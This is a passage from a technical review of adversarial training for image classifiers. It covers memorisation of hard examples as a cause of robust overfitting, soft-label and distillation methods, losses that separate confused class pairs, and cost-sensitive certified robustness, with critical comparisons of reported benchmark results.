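The main rival explanation is that robust overfitting comes from a minority of training images that the network can fit only by memorising them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training, then tracked the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest. After the learning rate fell at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the easy images stayed the same, while accuracy on the hard images began to climb and robust accuracy on the test images began to fall. Both changes were larger at larger perturbation budgets.

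They also explain why attacks make hard images much harder. In a two-class model, an image's effect on the weight updates is roughly proportional to the probability the network gives the wrong class. If an attack lowers the true class's score from 5 to 4.5 on an easy image, the wrong class's probability rises from 0.7% to 1.1%. The same drop of 0.5 on a hard image, from 1 to 0.5, raises it from 27% to 38%. Adversarial training therefore focuses even more on the images least typical of their class.

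Lee and colleagues then removed the hard images partway through training. This improved test accuracy more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Because they intervened on the training data, the result is stronger evidence than a correlation. The best number of images to remove is difficult to find, so they developed a form of label smoothing that smooths the labels of harder images more.

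*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) identified such images more strictly. It trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each, and tested every training image under attack at each network's best checkpoint. All 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 images. The set shrank to 1,559 for a much larger network, so these images are difficult relative to the network's capacity and not simply mislabelled. The set's size also depended on the perturbation budget, with 38 images at 2/255 and 7,865 at 10/255.

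In their most telling experiment, they shuffled the labels of these images and left all the other labels correct. The network still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the shuffled images. Robust test accuracy rose and fell along almost the same curve as with the correct labels, so the network had evidently learned nothing from those labels that helped it classify new images. By contrast, shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images severely reduced test accuracy.

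Lee and Chung use a two-layer network to show how memorisation could harm other images:

1. The network learns a robust feature that classifies most of the training images, and their loss becomes small.
2. The images without a usable feature still have a large loss, so they dominate further training.
3. The network reduces that loss by responding to chance patterns in individual images.
4. An attacker can add those patterns to new images and override the robust feature.

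The proof depends on strong assumptions. The training attack can change only the part of an image that carries the robust feature, but the test attack can change the whole image. Real adversarial training perturbs all the pixels, which should make chance patterns harder to exploit.

The behaviour of real networks nevertheless fits this account. Under attack, the final network trained with the standard recipe misclassified 10.2% of test images that the best checkpoint had classified correctly, and correctly classified 3.3% that the best checkpoint had misclassified. Without an attack, it still classified more than 95% of the first group correctly, so it had kept enough information to recognise those images but had become more sensitive to perturbations. With TRADES, the two figures were 7.3% and 3.7%.

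Label noise is a related explanation. An attacked image keeps its original label during training, even if the perturbation has changed what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues found such images among those that AutoAttack produces, although their network was far more robust and the images came from the test set. If something similar happens during training, the network has to memorise some wrong labels. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* shows theoretically that a simple network can classify clean images well while memorising how to resist attacks on its training images. A classifier that is robust on new images needs a much more complex representation.

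The memorisation explanation currently has stronger experimental support, because researchers have removed or relabelled the suspected images and observed the effect on test accuracy. But memorisation does not rule out a role for cross-class features. Wei and colleagues include memorisation in the second stage of training, and fitting unlearnable images may displace the shared features. Both explanations predict that suitable soft labels will reduce robust overfitting, either by preserving shared features or by removing the pressure to memorise.

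Measuring CAS in a network trained only on learnable images could separate the effects of memorisation from those of losing shared features. If robust accuracy held steady while CAS fell, the loss of shared features could not be enough on its own to cause robust overfitting. If both held steady, memorisation might cause the loss of shared features, and a defence that raised CAS without addressing memorisation could leave the underlying cause of robust overfitting in place.

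## Training with labels that express class similarity

Soft labels should reduce robust overfitting under either explanation of it, and they can also add information about class confusion to training. They improve robustness, but it is much less clear how much of the improvement comes from the class similarities they contain.

### One cat image with three labels

A soft label gives every class $k$ a target probability $t_k$, and cross-entropy becomes

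$$L = -\sum_k t_k \log p_k.$$

A gradient step on this loss changes each logit in proportion to $t_k - p_k$, the target minus the network's current probability. The change is zero when the probabilities equal the label.

Given an image of a cat, the toy classifier used earlier outputs probabilities of 0.71 for cat, 0.26 for dog and 0.04 for truck. The table compares three possible labels for this image.

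| Label | Target (cat, dog, truck) | Loss | Lowest possible loss | Push on cat | Push on dog | Push on truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1, 0, 0 | 0.35 | 0 | +0.29 | −0.26 | −0.04 |
| Uniformly smoothed | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.64 | +0.09 | −0.16 | +0.06 |
| Extra probability on dog | 0.80, 0.18, 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.57 | +0.09 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

With the uniform label, training raises the truck logit because the network assigns truck a lower probability than the label does. With the third label, training slightly lowers the logits of both wrong classes.

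The labels also lead to different end points. With a one-hot label, the push never quite disappears, so the cat logit's lead keeps growing. With the uniform label, the lead settles at 2.08 over both dog and truck. With the third label, it settles at 1.49 over dog and 3.69 over truck. The smaller lead over dog is a reason to doubt labels like the third, because attacks reach dog most often. The argument in their favour is that a network may only be able to gain a larger lead over dog by memorising individual training images, and that lead would not carry over to new ones.

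If the attack has succeeded in swapping the cat and dog logits, all three labels push the dog logit down strongly, by 0.71, 0.61 and 0.53. The choice of label therefore matters most for images that the network already classifies correctly. Late in adversarial training, that is nearly all of the training set.

### Labels from an adversarially trained teacher

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a teacher network that has already been trained. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, used an adversarially trained teacher and dropped the original labels entirely. Their method, RSLAD (Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation), minimises

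$$(1-\alpha)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big),$$

where $T$ and $S$ are the probabilities of the teacher and student and α balances clean against attacked images. PGD chooses the attacked image $x'$ to make the second divergence as large as possible. Because the teacher stays fixed, the student's gradient is the same as with cross-entropy and the soft label $T(x)$. The teacher sees only the clean image.

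The main CIFAR-10 experiment used RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 student from a much larger WideResNet-34-10 teacher, which had been trained with TRADES and scored 53.08% under AutoAttack. The student scored 51.49%, compared with 45.83% for the same network after standard adversarial training and 49.23% after TRADES. Its clean accuracy was 83.38%, the same as after standard adversarial training. These scores are well below today's best, so the differences between them now matter more than the scores themselves.

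ARD, an earlier distillation method that still uses one-hot labels in its attack and in part of its loss, scored 49.19% after 200 epochs. Training it for 300 epochs, as in RSLAD, raised the score to 49.70%. With 300 epochs, using the teacher's probabilities only in the attack gave 50.35%, and using them only in the training loss gave 49.94%. Some of RSLAD's advantage therefore comes from the attack rather than from the labels the student learns to match.

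Zi and colleagues then ran RSLAD with the same student and training procedure but three kinds of soft label: uniformly smoothed labels, the probabilities predicted by an ordinarily trained teacher, and those predicted by the adversarially trained teacher.

| Source of the soft labels | Clean, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform smoothing | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
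| Ordinarily trained teacher | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |

The robust teacher's labels beat uniform labels by 3.6 points and the other teacher's labels by 8.6, so the gain depends on how the labels are softened. The robust teacher's labels also almost eliminated robust overfitting, while the network trained on uniform labels lost four points between its best checkpoint and the end of training. Lower clean accuracy offsets only about two points of the gain.

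The comparison is the best evidence that the content of a soft label matters, but it does not isolate class similarity, because the labels also differ in how soft they are. Uniform smoothing softens every label equally, whereas the robust teacher's labels are softer for some images than for others. The ordinarily trained teacher puts nearly all the probability on the true class, so its labels are close to one-hot.

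That last difference may explain why the ordinary teacher did so badly, even though it has presumably also learned that cats resemble dogs. Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*, split the distillation loss into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\|S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b^T\|b^S) + (1 - p_y^T)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^T\|q^S).$$

Here $b$ is the split of probability between the true class and all the others combined, and $q$ gives each wrong class's share of the remainder. In ordinary training without attacks, they found that $q$ is the main reason distillation works. *Rethinking Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also notes that the factor $1 - p_y^T$ suppresses $q$ when the teacher is confident. The weight on $q$ is 0.30 when the teacher is 70% certain of "cat", but only 0.01 when it is 99% certain. The ordinary teacher's poor result is therefore weak evidence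 against class similarity. A fairer test would first soften the ordinary teacher's probabilities until they were as uncertain as the robust teacher's.

A stronger teacher does not always produce a more robust student. Across six teachers of increasing size, the student's robustness rose up to the WideResNet-34-10 teacher and then fell. A ResNet-18 student became more robust than its ResNet-18 teacher, so some of the benefit comes from the form of the labels and does not require a stronger teacher.

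### Labels from the network's own predictions

Other methods avoid the separate teacher. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, take the labels from a running average of the network's own weights. After each update, the average θ̄ moves slightly towards the current weights θ:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.995\,\bar\theta + 0.005\,\theta.$$

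The averaged network classifies the clean image. Their method, ADR, divides its logits by a temperature τ before applying softmax, which spreads the probabilities more evenly when τ is above 1, and mixes the result $P$ with the one-hot label:

$$t = \lambda_i P + (1 - \lambda_i)\, y, \qquad \lambda_i = \lambda - (P_{\max} - P_y).$$

If the second formula gives a negative $\lambda_i$, ADR sets it to zero. On CIFAR-10, λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during training and τ falls from 2.5 to 2, so the labels depend more on the averaged network as it improves.

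The correction in $\lambda_i$ keeps the true class the most probable in the label. Suppose the averaged network misclassifies a cat as a dog, with probabilities of 0.30 for cat, 0.60 for dog and 0.10 for truck. With λ at 0.95, $\lambda_i$ falls to 0.65, and the label becomes 0.545 for cat, 0.39 for dog and 0.065 for truck. Both the attack and the training loss use this label.

ADR adds one forward pass per training step. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, an epoch took 83 seconds with ADR and 81 with standard adversarial training. For a WideResNet-34-10, the architecture of the RSLAD teacher, standard adversarial training took 575 seconds per epoch, about seven times as long as for the ResNet-18. Training a teacher can therefore take far longer than training the student.

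Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, average the network's predictions instead of its weights. Their method, SGLR (Self-Guided Label Refinement), combines the probabilities for the clean and attacked versions of an image, adds them to a running average $\tilde p$, and mixes that average with the one-hot label:

$$\tilde p \leftarrow a\,\tilde p + (1-a)\big[b\,p(x) + (1-b)\,p(x')\big], \qquad t = r\,\tilde p + (1-r)\,y.$$

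The numbers $a$, $b$ and $r$ are fixed. The reported count is two forward passes per training iteration for SGLR and three for RSLAD. SGLR also has no teacher to train.

The following table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with each method next to the baselines from the same paper.

| Method | Standard training, best | TRADES, best | Soft labels, best | Standard training, end | Soft labels, end |
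|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 45.83% | 49.23% | 51.49% | 43.64% | 51.32% |
| ADR | 48.81% | 50.10% | 50.38% | 43.19% | 47.18% |
| SGLR | 47.7% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 40.2% | 50.2% |

The three methods score within about a point of one another at the best checkpoint. Their gains over standard training range from 1.6 to 5.7 points, mostly because the baselines differ by three points, even though they all use the same network and nominally the same training recipe. A large gain over a weak baseline therefore doesn't show that a method's labels are better.

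The gains over TRADES are smaller. Zi and colleagues suggest this is because the divergence term in TRADES already amounts to training with a soft label. Softening the labels within TRADES gave 51.02% with ADR, a gain of 0.9 points, and 50.7% with SGLR, a gain of 1.7 points.

Comparisons between the methods also need care. Wu and colleagues list ADR at 28.50% on CIFAR-100 and RSLAD at 26.70%. But the ADR figure includes weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation, which also trains the network to tolerate small changes to its weights. ADR alone scored 26.87%, about the same as RSLAD.

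Yu and colleagues also tested uniform smoothing on their baseline. It raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.7% to 48.4%, a fifth of the improvement from SGLR, but accuracy had fallen to 44.6% by the end of training. This agrees well with the result of Zi and colleagues, and it is harder to attribute to the amount of softening, because SGLR's labels can be sharper than uniform ones and still work better. Uniform smoothing with $r = 0.2$ gives a cat image a label of 82% cat. SGLR with the same $r$, which did best in Yu and colleagues' tests at the standard temperature, gives 92% cat if the running average is 60% cat.

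Softening the labels further, by raising $r$ from 0.2 to 0.8, reduced robust accuracy from 54.9% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 83.5% to 69.1%.

### Class averages instead of single predictions

The labels described so far depend on the individual image. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, brought in averages over whole classes, which makes their method the closest of the four to using a confusion matrix. They started from the divergence term in TRADES and proved that its gradient is the same as that of two simpler terms. One is cross-entropy, with the clean image's probabilities as a soft label. The other compares the logit gaps between all pairs of classes:

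$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\big[(z_j - z_k) - (z'_j - z'_k)\big]^2, \qquad w_{jk} = p_j\, p_k.$$

Here $z$ and $p$ are the logits and probabilities for the clean image, and $z'$ are the logits for the attacked image. TRADES therefore already gives the most weight to the class pairs that are hardest for the network to separate. For the cat image in the toy example, the cat–dog pair gets 84% of the total weight.

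When the network misjudges an image, these weights emphasise the wrong pairs. Cui and colleagues therefore replaced $p$ with the average probabilities of all images in the same class. This average resembles a row of a confusion matrix for clean images, but it adds up probabilities instead of counting predictions. They also raised the weights to the power 0.4 to make them more even. Finally, they let gradients from the pairwise term reach the attacked image's logits too. The method needs no teacher and no extra pass through the network.

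They added these changes one at a time to a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100.

| Loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original divergence term | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Rewritten as two terms | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| With gradients to both sets of logits | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| With smoothed weights for each image | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| With smoothed class-average weights | 65.76% | 31.91% |

Smoothing the weights raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.28 points, while switching to class averages raised it by only 0.21. The switch had a larger effect on clean accuracy, which rose by 1.6 points.

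Smoothing also reduces the focus on confused pairs. In the cat example, it cuts the cat–dog pair's share of the weight from 84% to 57% and multiplies the total weight by about four. Most of the robustness gain therefore came from spreading the weight over more pairs or from making the whole term stronger.

The advantage shrinks with more training data. On CIFAR-100 with 50 million synthetic images, the new loss raised AutoAttack accuracy from 38.83% to 39.37%. On CIFAR-10 with 20 million, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 67.31% to 67.75% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.44% to 92.16%.

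Class similarity can also come from language. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, has no separate layer of class prototypes and scores an image by comparing its features with the features of a text. When Cui and colleagues distilled a large CLIP model into a smaller one, their loss raised accuracy on ImageNet from 60.85% to 61.62%. In this experiment they used weights for individual images instead of class averages and did not test the smaller model against adversarial attacks, so the result does not show whether similarity learned from text would make a classifier more robust.

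### Separating class similarity from other effects

Weight averaging improves robustness even with one-hot labels, and ADR's labels come from a weight-averaged network. Wu and colleagues tested averaging with and without ADR's labels, so readers can subtract the effect of averaging. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy.

| Network and dataset | Averaging alone | Averaging with ADR labels | Difference |
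|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.93% | 50.85% | +0.92 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 26.27% | 27.51% | +1.24 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet-200 | 19.30% | 20.23% | +0.93 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 53.97% | 54.10% | +0.13 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 30.22% | 30.46% | +0.24 |
| WideResNet-34-10, TinyImageNet-200 | 22.77% | 23.01% | +0.24 |

The labels add about one point of robust accuracy for the small network, but the gain for the larger one is so small that it could be due to chance, because robust accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack had a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.18 points over five runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues did not tune ADR's settings for the larger network, which may partly explain the smaller gain.

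Better calibration is another possible explanation for the gain. A network is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Yu and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. At the best checkpoint, SGLR reduced the gap from 0.18 to 0.11 under PGD but increased it from 0.07 to 0.20 under Square Attack. Since calibration got worse under Square Attack, it probably does not explain the whole gain.

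There is stronger evidence that SGLR reduces memorisation. Yu and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. A network trained with one-hot labels eventually fitted almost all of the labels, including the wrong ones, and its training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by over 50 percentage points. With SGLR, training accuracy stayed below the share of images with untouched labels, and the gap between training and test accuracy almost disappeared. Labels could have this effect without expressing class similarity, if they were softer for images that the network finds difficult. Lee and colleagues' label smoothing uses the same principle, softening the labels of hard images more than those of easy ones.

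None of these comparisons keeps each label's softness fixed and changes only how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. An experiment could do this by training the same network on four versions of a teacher's labels. Suppose the teacher assigns more probability to deer than to dog for one cat image, although it does the opposite for most cat images.

| Version of the label | Cat | Dog | Deer | Truck | What it keeps |
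|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's label | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.03 | Similarities of this image |
| Class-average shares | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Similarities of cats in general |
| Shuffled wrong classes | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 | Only the uneven spread |
| Even spread | 0.80 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | Only the difficulty of the image |

The difference in robust accuracy between the teacher's labels and the shuffled ones would measure the total value of class similarity. The difference between class-average shares and an even spread would measure the gain from using a confusion matrix alone. If the teacher's labels gave higher robust accuracy than the class averages, much of the useful similarity would be specific to individual images, and a confusion matrix with one row per class would miss it.

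Each image should keep the same shuffled label throughout training. The push on a logit is proportional to $t_k - p_k$, so labels reshuffled every epoch would average out to an even spread. All four networks should also train against the same attack, because RSLAD gained robustness from changing the attack's loss alone. The effect may be only a few tenths of a point, so each version would need several runs.

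## Pushing confused pairs apart in the loss

If a soft label gives a cat image some probability of being a dog, training stops widening the cat logit's lead over the dog logit once that lead is modest. Several research groups have instead changed the loss to require a larger lead over the classes most often confused with the true one.

The simplest version adds a penalty for a chosen list of pairs. *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* (2026) uses this penalty for an image of class $y$:

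$$\sum_{j} A_{yj}\,\max\big(0,\; m_{yj} - (z_y - z_j)\big).$$

Here $m_{yj}$ is the lead that class $y$ should have over class $j$, and $A_{yj}$ is the weight of the pair, which is zero for pairs not on the list. If cat should lead dog by 1.5, the toy classifier's logits of 2 for cat and 1 for dog give a penalty of 0.5. If cat and truck are not a listed pair, cat's lead over truck does not affect the penalty. The study uses clean images of letters, so it does not show whether the penalty helps under attack.

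### Weights that depend on the angle to each prototype

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, Hou and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks mostly push images toward similar classes. Their training method, SPAT (self-paced adversarial training), computes a weight for every class from the current position of each image's features, rather than using a fixed list of pairs.

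SPAT scales all prototypes to length one and all features to length $s$. The logit of class $k$ is then $z_k = s\cos\theta_k$, where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and the prototype. The loss on clean images multiplies each logit by a weight:

$$L_{\text{acc}} = -\log \frac{e^{g_y z_y}}{e^{g_y z_y} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{g_j z_j}}, \qquad g_y = 1 - \cos\theta_y + \beta, \qquad g_j = \cos\theta_j + \beta.$$

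A wrong class gets a larger weight when the features are closer to its prototype. The following table uses the paper's defaults, $s = 5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, with cosines chosen to give the same probabilities as the toy classifier. It treats the weights as constants when computing how strongly a training step pushes each logit.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the prototype | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
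| Ordinary logit | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Weighted logit | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.15 |
| Push without weights | +0.29 | −0.26 | −0.04 |
| Push with weights | +0.27 | −0.32 | −0.03 |

With the weights applied, cat and dog are tied instead of cat leading, and the loss rises from 0.35 to 0.79. The gradient pushing the dog logit down grows by 23%, while the gradient pushing the truck logit down shrinks by 22%.

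The weights also have an effect unrelated to confused pairs. The true class's weight falls as the image moves closer to its own prototype. With ten classes, an image that lies exactly on its prototype and at right angles to the other nine gets a weighted probability of only 23%, so its loss is still 1.46. Training therefore keeps updating the model on images that would have almost no effect under ordinary cross-entropy.

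The second part of SPAT changes the TRADES term that compares the probabilities $p$ for the clean image with the probabilities $p'$ for the attacked one. It reduces the weight of the usual divergence to $\alpha = 0.2$ and adds a consistency term:

$$\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') + \sum_j \Big[p_j \log\frac{p_j}{p'_j}\Big]^2.$$

In the divergence, classes that gain probability make negative contributions, which partly cancel the positive contributions from classes that lose it. Squaring prevents this cancellation. If an attack swaps the cat and dog logits in the toy example, the divergence is 0.45 and the new expression is 0.65. If the attack only lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit by 0.2 each, both are about 0.016. In that case the truck class contributes less than 0.1% of the squared sum, so the new expression acts almost entirely on the classes the network already considers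 likely.

### How much of SPAT's gain survives stronger attacks

Hou and colleagues removed the two parts separately from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. All four networks in the table use scaled features and prototypes.

| Pair weights | Consistency term | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 83.33% | 54.58% |
| Yes | No | 84.01% | 56.14% |
| No | Yes | 82.49% | 58.74% |
| Yes | Yes | 84.26% | 59.56% |

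The complete method gains 5.0 points, but most of that comes from the consistency term. The pair weights add 1.6 points without that term and 0.8 with it. Scaling the features and prototypes also matters. Without scaling, TRADES scored 51.82%, and adding both of SPAT's parts raised that by only 1.7 points.

Robustness under PGD also depends heavily on the feature length $s$. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased accuracy under attack from 49.52% to 61.02% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.57% to 81.24%. The increase in $s$ changed accuracy under PGD more than twice as much as the pair weights and consistency term did together. All of these ablations use 20-step PGD, and the main comparison shows why that is a problem.

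| Training method | Clean | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.35% | 46.70% | 45.73% | 48.62% | 46.90% |
| TRADES | 82.12% | 51.82% | 50.21% | 49.96% | 47.32% |
| MART | 83.08% | 54.87% | 52.97% | 51.23% | 47.87% |
| SPAT | 84.08% | 58.33% | 58.11% | 50.60% | 48.09% |

SPAT beats TRADES by 6.5 points under 20-step PGD and by 0.8 under AutoAttack. It beats MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives misclassified images extra weight, by 0.2 points under AutoAttack, but the paper reports a standard deviation of up to 0.5 over four runs.

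The Carlini–Wagner attack used here works on differences between logits, whereas PGD follows the gradient of cross-entropy. Switching from 100-step PGD to Carlini–Wagner lowers the score of TRADES by 0.3 points and that of SPAT by 7.5. SPAT therefore seems to leave most adversarial examples in place but make them harder to find using cross-entropy, which can happen through gradient masking.

The AutoAttack column also needs caution. The standard network scores 46.90% under AutoAttack but 45.73% under 100-step PGD. AutoAttack is the stronger test, so it should almost always give the lower score. Perhaps the attack ran with weaker settings, or the two scores come from different checkpoints. The 1.2-point discrepancy is larger than SPAT's gain over TRADES.

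On a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, Hou and colleagues report that SPAT reached 54.92% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.40% for TRADES. SPAT was slightly worse under Carlini–Wagner (55.60% against 56.18%) and on clean images (85.13% against 86.36%). The TRADES figures come from another paper, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

SPAT's effect on the confused pairs is unclear. A network trained with SPAT classified 30.6% of attacked dog images as cats, down from over 40% for an ordinarily trained network, but almost any form of adversarial training would lower that number. Comparing SPAT's confusion matrix with that of TRADES would show whether the pair weights moved cats and dogs apart.

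### Wider angles between the prototypes of confused classes

Mei and colleagues act on the prototypes directly. They first identify the pairs in which each class is the other's most common wrong answer, such as cat and dog. Then they set a target for the cosine between every two prototypes:

$$\Sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i = j,\\ \Theta - \zeta & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are such a pair},\\ \Theta + \tilde\zeta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

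The starting value is $\Theta = -1/(K-1)$ for $K$ classes, or −1/9 for CIFAR-10. This is the lowest cosine that ten vectors can all have with one another, and networks approach this arrangement in neural collapse. With $\zeta = 0.1$, the target for cat and dog becomes −0.211, which widens the angle between their prototypes from 96.4° to 102.2°.

The starting arrangement already spreads the prototypes as far apart as possible, so widening one angle narrows others. The amount $\tilde\zeta$ makes up for this. If CIFAR-10's ten classes formed five separate pairs, $\tilde\zeta$ would be 0.0125, and the angle between unpaired classes would shrink slightly, to 95.7°.

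Training minimises two squared errors, one between the prototypes' pairwise cosines and the targets in Σ, and the other between an image's logits and the row of Σ for its true class. In the five-pair case, the target logits for a cat image are 1 for cat, −0.21 for dog and −0.10 for truck, so the target lead over dog is 10% larger than the lead over truck. The soft label that moved extra probability to dog had the opposite effect, making the target lead much smaller over dog than over truck.

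The next table compares the method with three others on CIFAR-10. Weight penalisation aims for the same cosine between all pairs of prototypes.

| Training method | ResNet-34, clean | ResNet-34, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 80.67% | 39.75% | 83.14% | 44.07% |
| Weight penalisation | 84.79% | 41.13% | 85.74% | 46.14% |
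| TRADES | 80.94% | 46.90% | 83.90% | 48.20% |
| Wider angles for confused pairs | 84.00% | 47.63% | 86.53% | 50.47% |

The gain over TRADES under AutoAttack is 0.7 points for the smaller network and 2.3 for the larger. Clean accuracy also rises by about three points for both, so the trade-off is better than it looks from robust accuracy alone. But the baselines are weak. Standard adversarial training scored 39.75% with this ResNet-34, whereas the soft-label studies reached 46% to 49% with the smaller ResNet-18.

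The comparison with weight penalisation comes closest to testing the effect of the wider angles, and the new method wins by 6.5 and 4.3 points. Six degrees between a few prototypes seems unlikely to explain gaps that large. The methods may differ in other ways, and the main results don't include a run of the new loss with $\zeta = 0$.

Mei and colleagues also applied the constraint to all symmetric pairs, but report little improvement. This may be because most class pairs are symmetric by their definition, and the prototypes of that many pairs cannot all move further apart at once.

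### Removing what an image has in common with its nearest rival

*Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) chooses a rival for each image instead of each class. For every attacked image in a batch, it finds the image from another class whose logits are nearest. It then removes the component of the attacked image's logits $z$ along the neighbour's logits $z^*$ and computes the loss on what remains. The clean image goes through the same step. To keep the loss low, the network has to use evidence for the true class that the neighbour does not share.

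The standard formula for such a removal, with strength λ, is

$$\tilde z = z - \lambda\,\frac{\langle z, z^*\rangle}{\|z^*\|^2}\, z^*.$$

If a cat image has logits (2, 1, −1) for cat, dog and truck, and its neighbour is a dog image with logits (1, 2, −1), full removal (λ = 1) leaves the cat image with logits (1.17, −0.67, −0.17). Cat's lead over dog grows from 1 to 1.83, but its lead over truck falls from 3 to 1.33. Both images share the evidence against truck, so the method removes most of it.

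The formula printed in the paper is different:

$$\tilde z = z - \lambda\,\frac{\langle z, z^*\rangle}{\|z\|^2}\, z.$$

This subtracts a multiple of the image's own logits, so it only shrinks them all by the same factor. In the example, full removal gives (0.33, 0.17, −0.17), and cat's lead over dog drops to 0.17. The loss is then higher when the two images have similar logits, so minimizing it still favors separating them. But the researchers set λ to 0.001, and at that value either formula changes the logits in this example by less than 0.2%.

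Using the printed form, the paper proves that the operation lowers the last layer's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the logits can change as the features change, and infers that robustness improves. But shrinking all of an image's logits by one factor shrinks the true class's lead by the same factor, so the attacker needs the same perturbation as before to change the prediction.

Singh and colleagues built their method on MART. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with baseline figures taken from earlier papers.

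| Dataset and network | TRADES | MART | Projection removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 49.37% | 47.49% | 49.14% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.94% | 51.10% | 51.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.71% | 25.13% | 26.31% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 49.51% | 44.98% | 48.35% |

Projection removal beats MART in all four rows but beats TRADES only on CIFAR-100, by 1.6 points. Under 20-step PGD, it beats TRADES in all four rows. When the researchers varied the strength λ a thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 0.1, accuracy under PGD stayed between 54.14% and 54.82%. They did not test λ = 0, so the gain over MART could have come from other parts of the training procedure.

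Some evidence suggests that the classes moved apart. On attacked images from ten CIFAR-100 classes, the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them was 0.46 with projection removal and 0.13 without it. AutoAttack scores with and without it would have shown whether the greater separation made the network more robust.

### Letting the user decide which confusions matter

The methods described so far choose pairs by how often or how easily the network confuses them. In some applications, the consequences of a mistake matter more than its frequency. For example, classifying a malicious program as harmless does more damage than the reverse. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) lets the user supply a matrix in which $C_{yj}$ is the cost of an attack that turns class $y$ into class $j$. A cost of zero means the confusion does not matter.

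Their training method provides a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget can cause a given confusion. For each image and each wrong class it computes $J_{yj}$, a guaranteed lower limit on the true class's lead under any allowed perturbation. If $J_{yj}$ is positive, no attack within the budget can make the network prefer class $j$. Apart from averaging over each class, the loss for one image is

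$$L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \alpha \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j} C_{yj}\, e^{-J_{yj}}\Big).$$

Suppose cat has a guaranteed lead of −0.5 over dog and 1.5 over truck. If only the confusion with dog has a cost, and that cost is 1, the logarithm is 0.97. If only the confusion with truck has a cost of 1, it is 0.20. Raising the truck cost to 10 increases this to 1.17, so training would push harder to separate cat from truck than it did to separate cat from dog, even though this image is already safe from being mistaken for a truck.

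Zhang and Evans compared their networks with one trained to resist all confusions equally. The percentages are the shares of images that the method could not certify against the listed confusions. The budget was 2/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.2 for MNIST's handwritten digits, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Confusions with a cost | Equal training | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 to 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
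| MNIST, ten most vulnerable | 11.14% | 7.02% |
| MNIST, ten chosen at random | 5.01% | 2.18% |
| CIFAR-10, frog to bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, dog to any class | 57.20% | 28.90% |
| CIFAR-10, any animal to any vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% |

Training can thus nearly eliminate a single confusion, even between digits as similar as 4 and 9. It is less effective against many confusions at once, especially the most vulnerable ones. The uncertified share fell by 37% for the ten most vulnerable confusions and by 56% for ten random ones.

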